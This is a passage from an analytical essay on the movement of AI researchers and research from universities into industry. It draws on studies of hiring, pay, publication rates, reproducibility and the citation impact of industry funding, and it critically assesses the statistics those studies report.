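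AI took the opposite path for many years, as large companies hired more scientists and published more papers. If AI does follow the older pattern, the result would probably be different. Universities could carry on with physics and chemistry when the telephone and chemical companies stopped, but few could afford to train the largest AI models if companies stopped sharing what they learn from them.

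### AI researchers move into companies

Companies already had a large lead in AI before ChatGPT. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) reported that industry built 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. They used size as a rough measure of a model's abilities and the computing power behind it. beSpacific's *Risk of ‘Industrial Capture’ Looms Over AI Revolution*, which covers the same research, reports that almost 70 percent of people with new AI doctorates went to work for companies in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004.

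In 2024, companies produced 90 percent of notable AI models, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That figure covers notable models, not just the largest, so it does not show that industry's share has fallen since 2021. According to the same paper, the US government gave universities $1.5 billion for AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone that year.

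*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) followed 42,000 AI researchers through US Census records. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Pay helps to explain the move. Between 2001 and the end of the period, the inflation-adjusted earnings of the best-paid 1 percent of researchers rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. Many of those who left universities were young and joined large, long-established companies.

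Researchers who moved permanently from a university to a company wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year on average. Their patents rose by 530 percent, but from a very low base, and they became only 6 percentage points more likely to patent anything in a given year. Some may have moved because they were tired of writing papers, and would have published less even if they had stayed.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and compared those whose papers a leading AI conference had accepted with similar people whose papers it had rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology company by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. This is good evidence that companies use publications to choose whom to hire.

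Researchers who moved to top companies then published less, and the economists estimate that the public lost about 1,000 AI papers and 2,000 other computer science papers a year. That loss is harder to measure, because comparing accepted and rejected authors shows what makes people move, but not what they would have written if they had stayed.

The same difficulty affects *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, which found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to industry. Young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to move. Suppose a scientist's papers usually receive 40 citations each, but one receives 400 and attracts a job offer. The next paper will probably receive far fewer than 400, wherever the scientist works.

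These studies describe people who left universities, while most of the staff at DeepMind and Inflection already worked for a company when a larger one bought it or hired them. Their publishing habits had probably changed in part before then. DNNresearch fits the studies better, because its three founders went almost directly from the University of Toronto to Google.

### What companies still publish

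Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined. But the conferences published 12,026 papers in 2024, ten times as many as in 2014, so a company could publish more papers every year and still account for a smaller share.

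Companies also publish outside conferences. Gnewuch and Ruas, who found a similar decline in papers that acknowledge industry funding, note that Meta and OpenAI released their reports on Llama and GPT-4 without going through a conference. A declining share of conference papers is therefore weak evidence of secrecy by itself.

The industry papers that do appear are better documented than they used to be. Coakley and colleagues used language models to check whether papers mentioned seven details that help others repeat an experiment, such as whether the code and data are available and which computers the team used. University papers did better until 2017, and industry papers have done better since 2018, but the two groups were about even over the whole period. The models checked only whether a paper mentioned each item, so a link to half of the code counted as much as a link to all of it.

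The improvement may partly reflect which papers companies choose not to publish. Suppose a lab writes 100 papers a year and releases the code for 50 of them. If its managers then block 40 of the papers without code, the share of published papers with code rises from 50 to 83 percent, although outsiders get no additional code and 40 fewer papers. Coakley and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage.

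### Whether funding shapes the questions

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. The true share is probably higher, because authors sometimes leave out their funders. The median industry-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for unfunded papers.

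Type of funding explains only a small part of these differences. Its correlation with number of citations was 0.133, which the paper interprets as 13.3 percent of the variation in citations. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is less than 2 percent. Companies may also choose to fund scientists who were already successful, and they release tools such as PyTorch that other researchers have to cite.

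The evidence that industry money narrows research is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Industry-funded papers sent 77 percent of their citations to the ten fields they cited most, against 75 percent for papers with other funding and 72 percent for unfunded papers. They cited other industry-funded work slightly more than average, but the other two groups favoured work funded like their own even more strongly. The groups differed more clearly in subject, with industry-funded papers citing more linguistics and papers with public or nonprofit funding leaning more towards theory. This is consistent with companies selling language models and rarely being able to sell theorems.

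All of this data ends in 2022, before ChatGPT gave companies a much stronger reason to concentrate on language models. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) reviews several studies that found AI research becoming narrower as industry's role grew. The timing alone doesn't prove that industry caused this, because university researchers also had good scientific reasons to adopt a method that worked.

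Companies can also influence what researchers study at labs they neither own nor fund. According to beSpacific, Nur Ahmed said many of the academics the MIT team interviewed had given up certain lines of research because "they feel they cannot compete with industry". They lacked the computers and engineers to build models like GPT-4. A university scientist in that position is free to choose a question but can't answer it, while a scientist at DeepMind may have the computers but need a manager's approval to use them.
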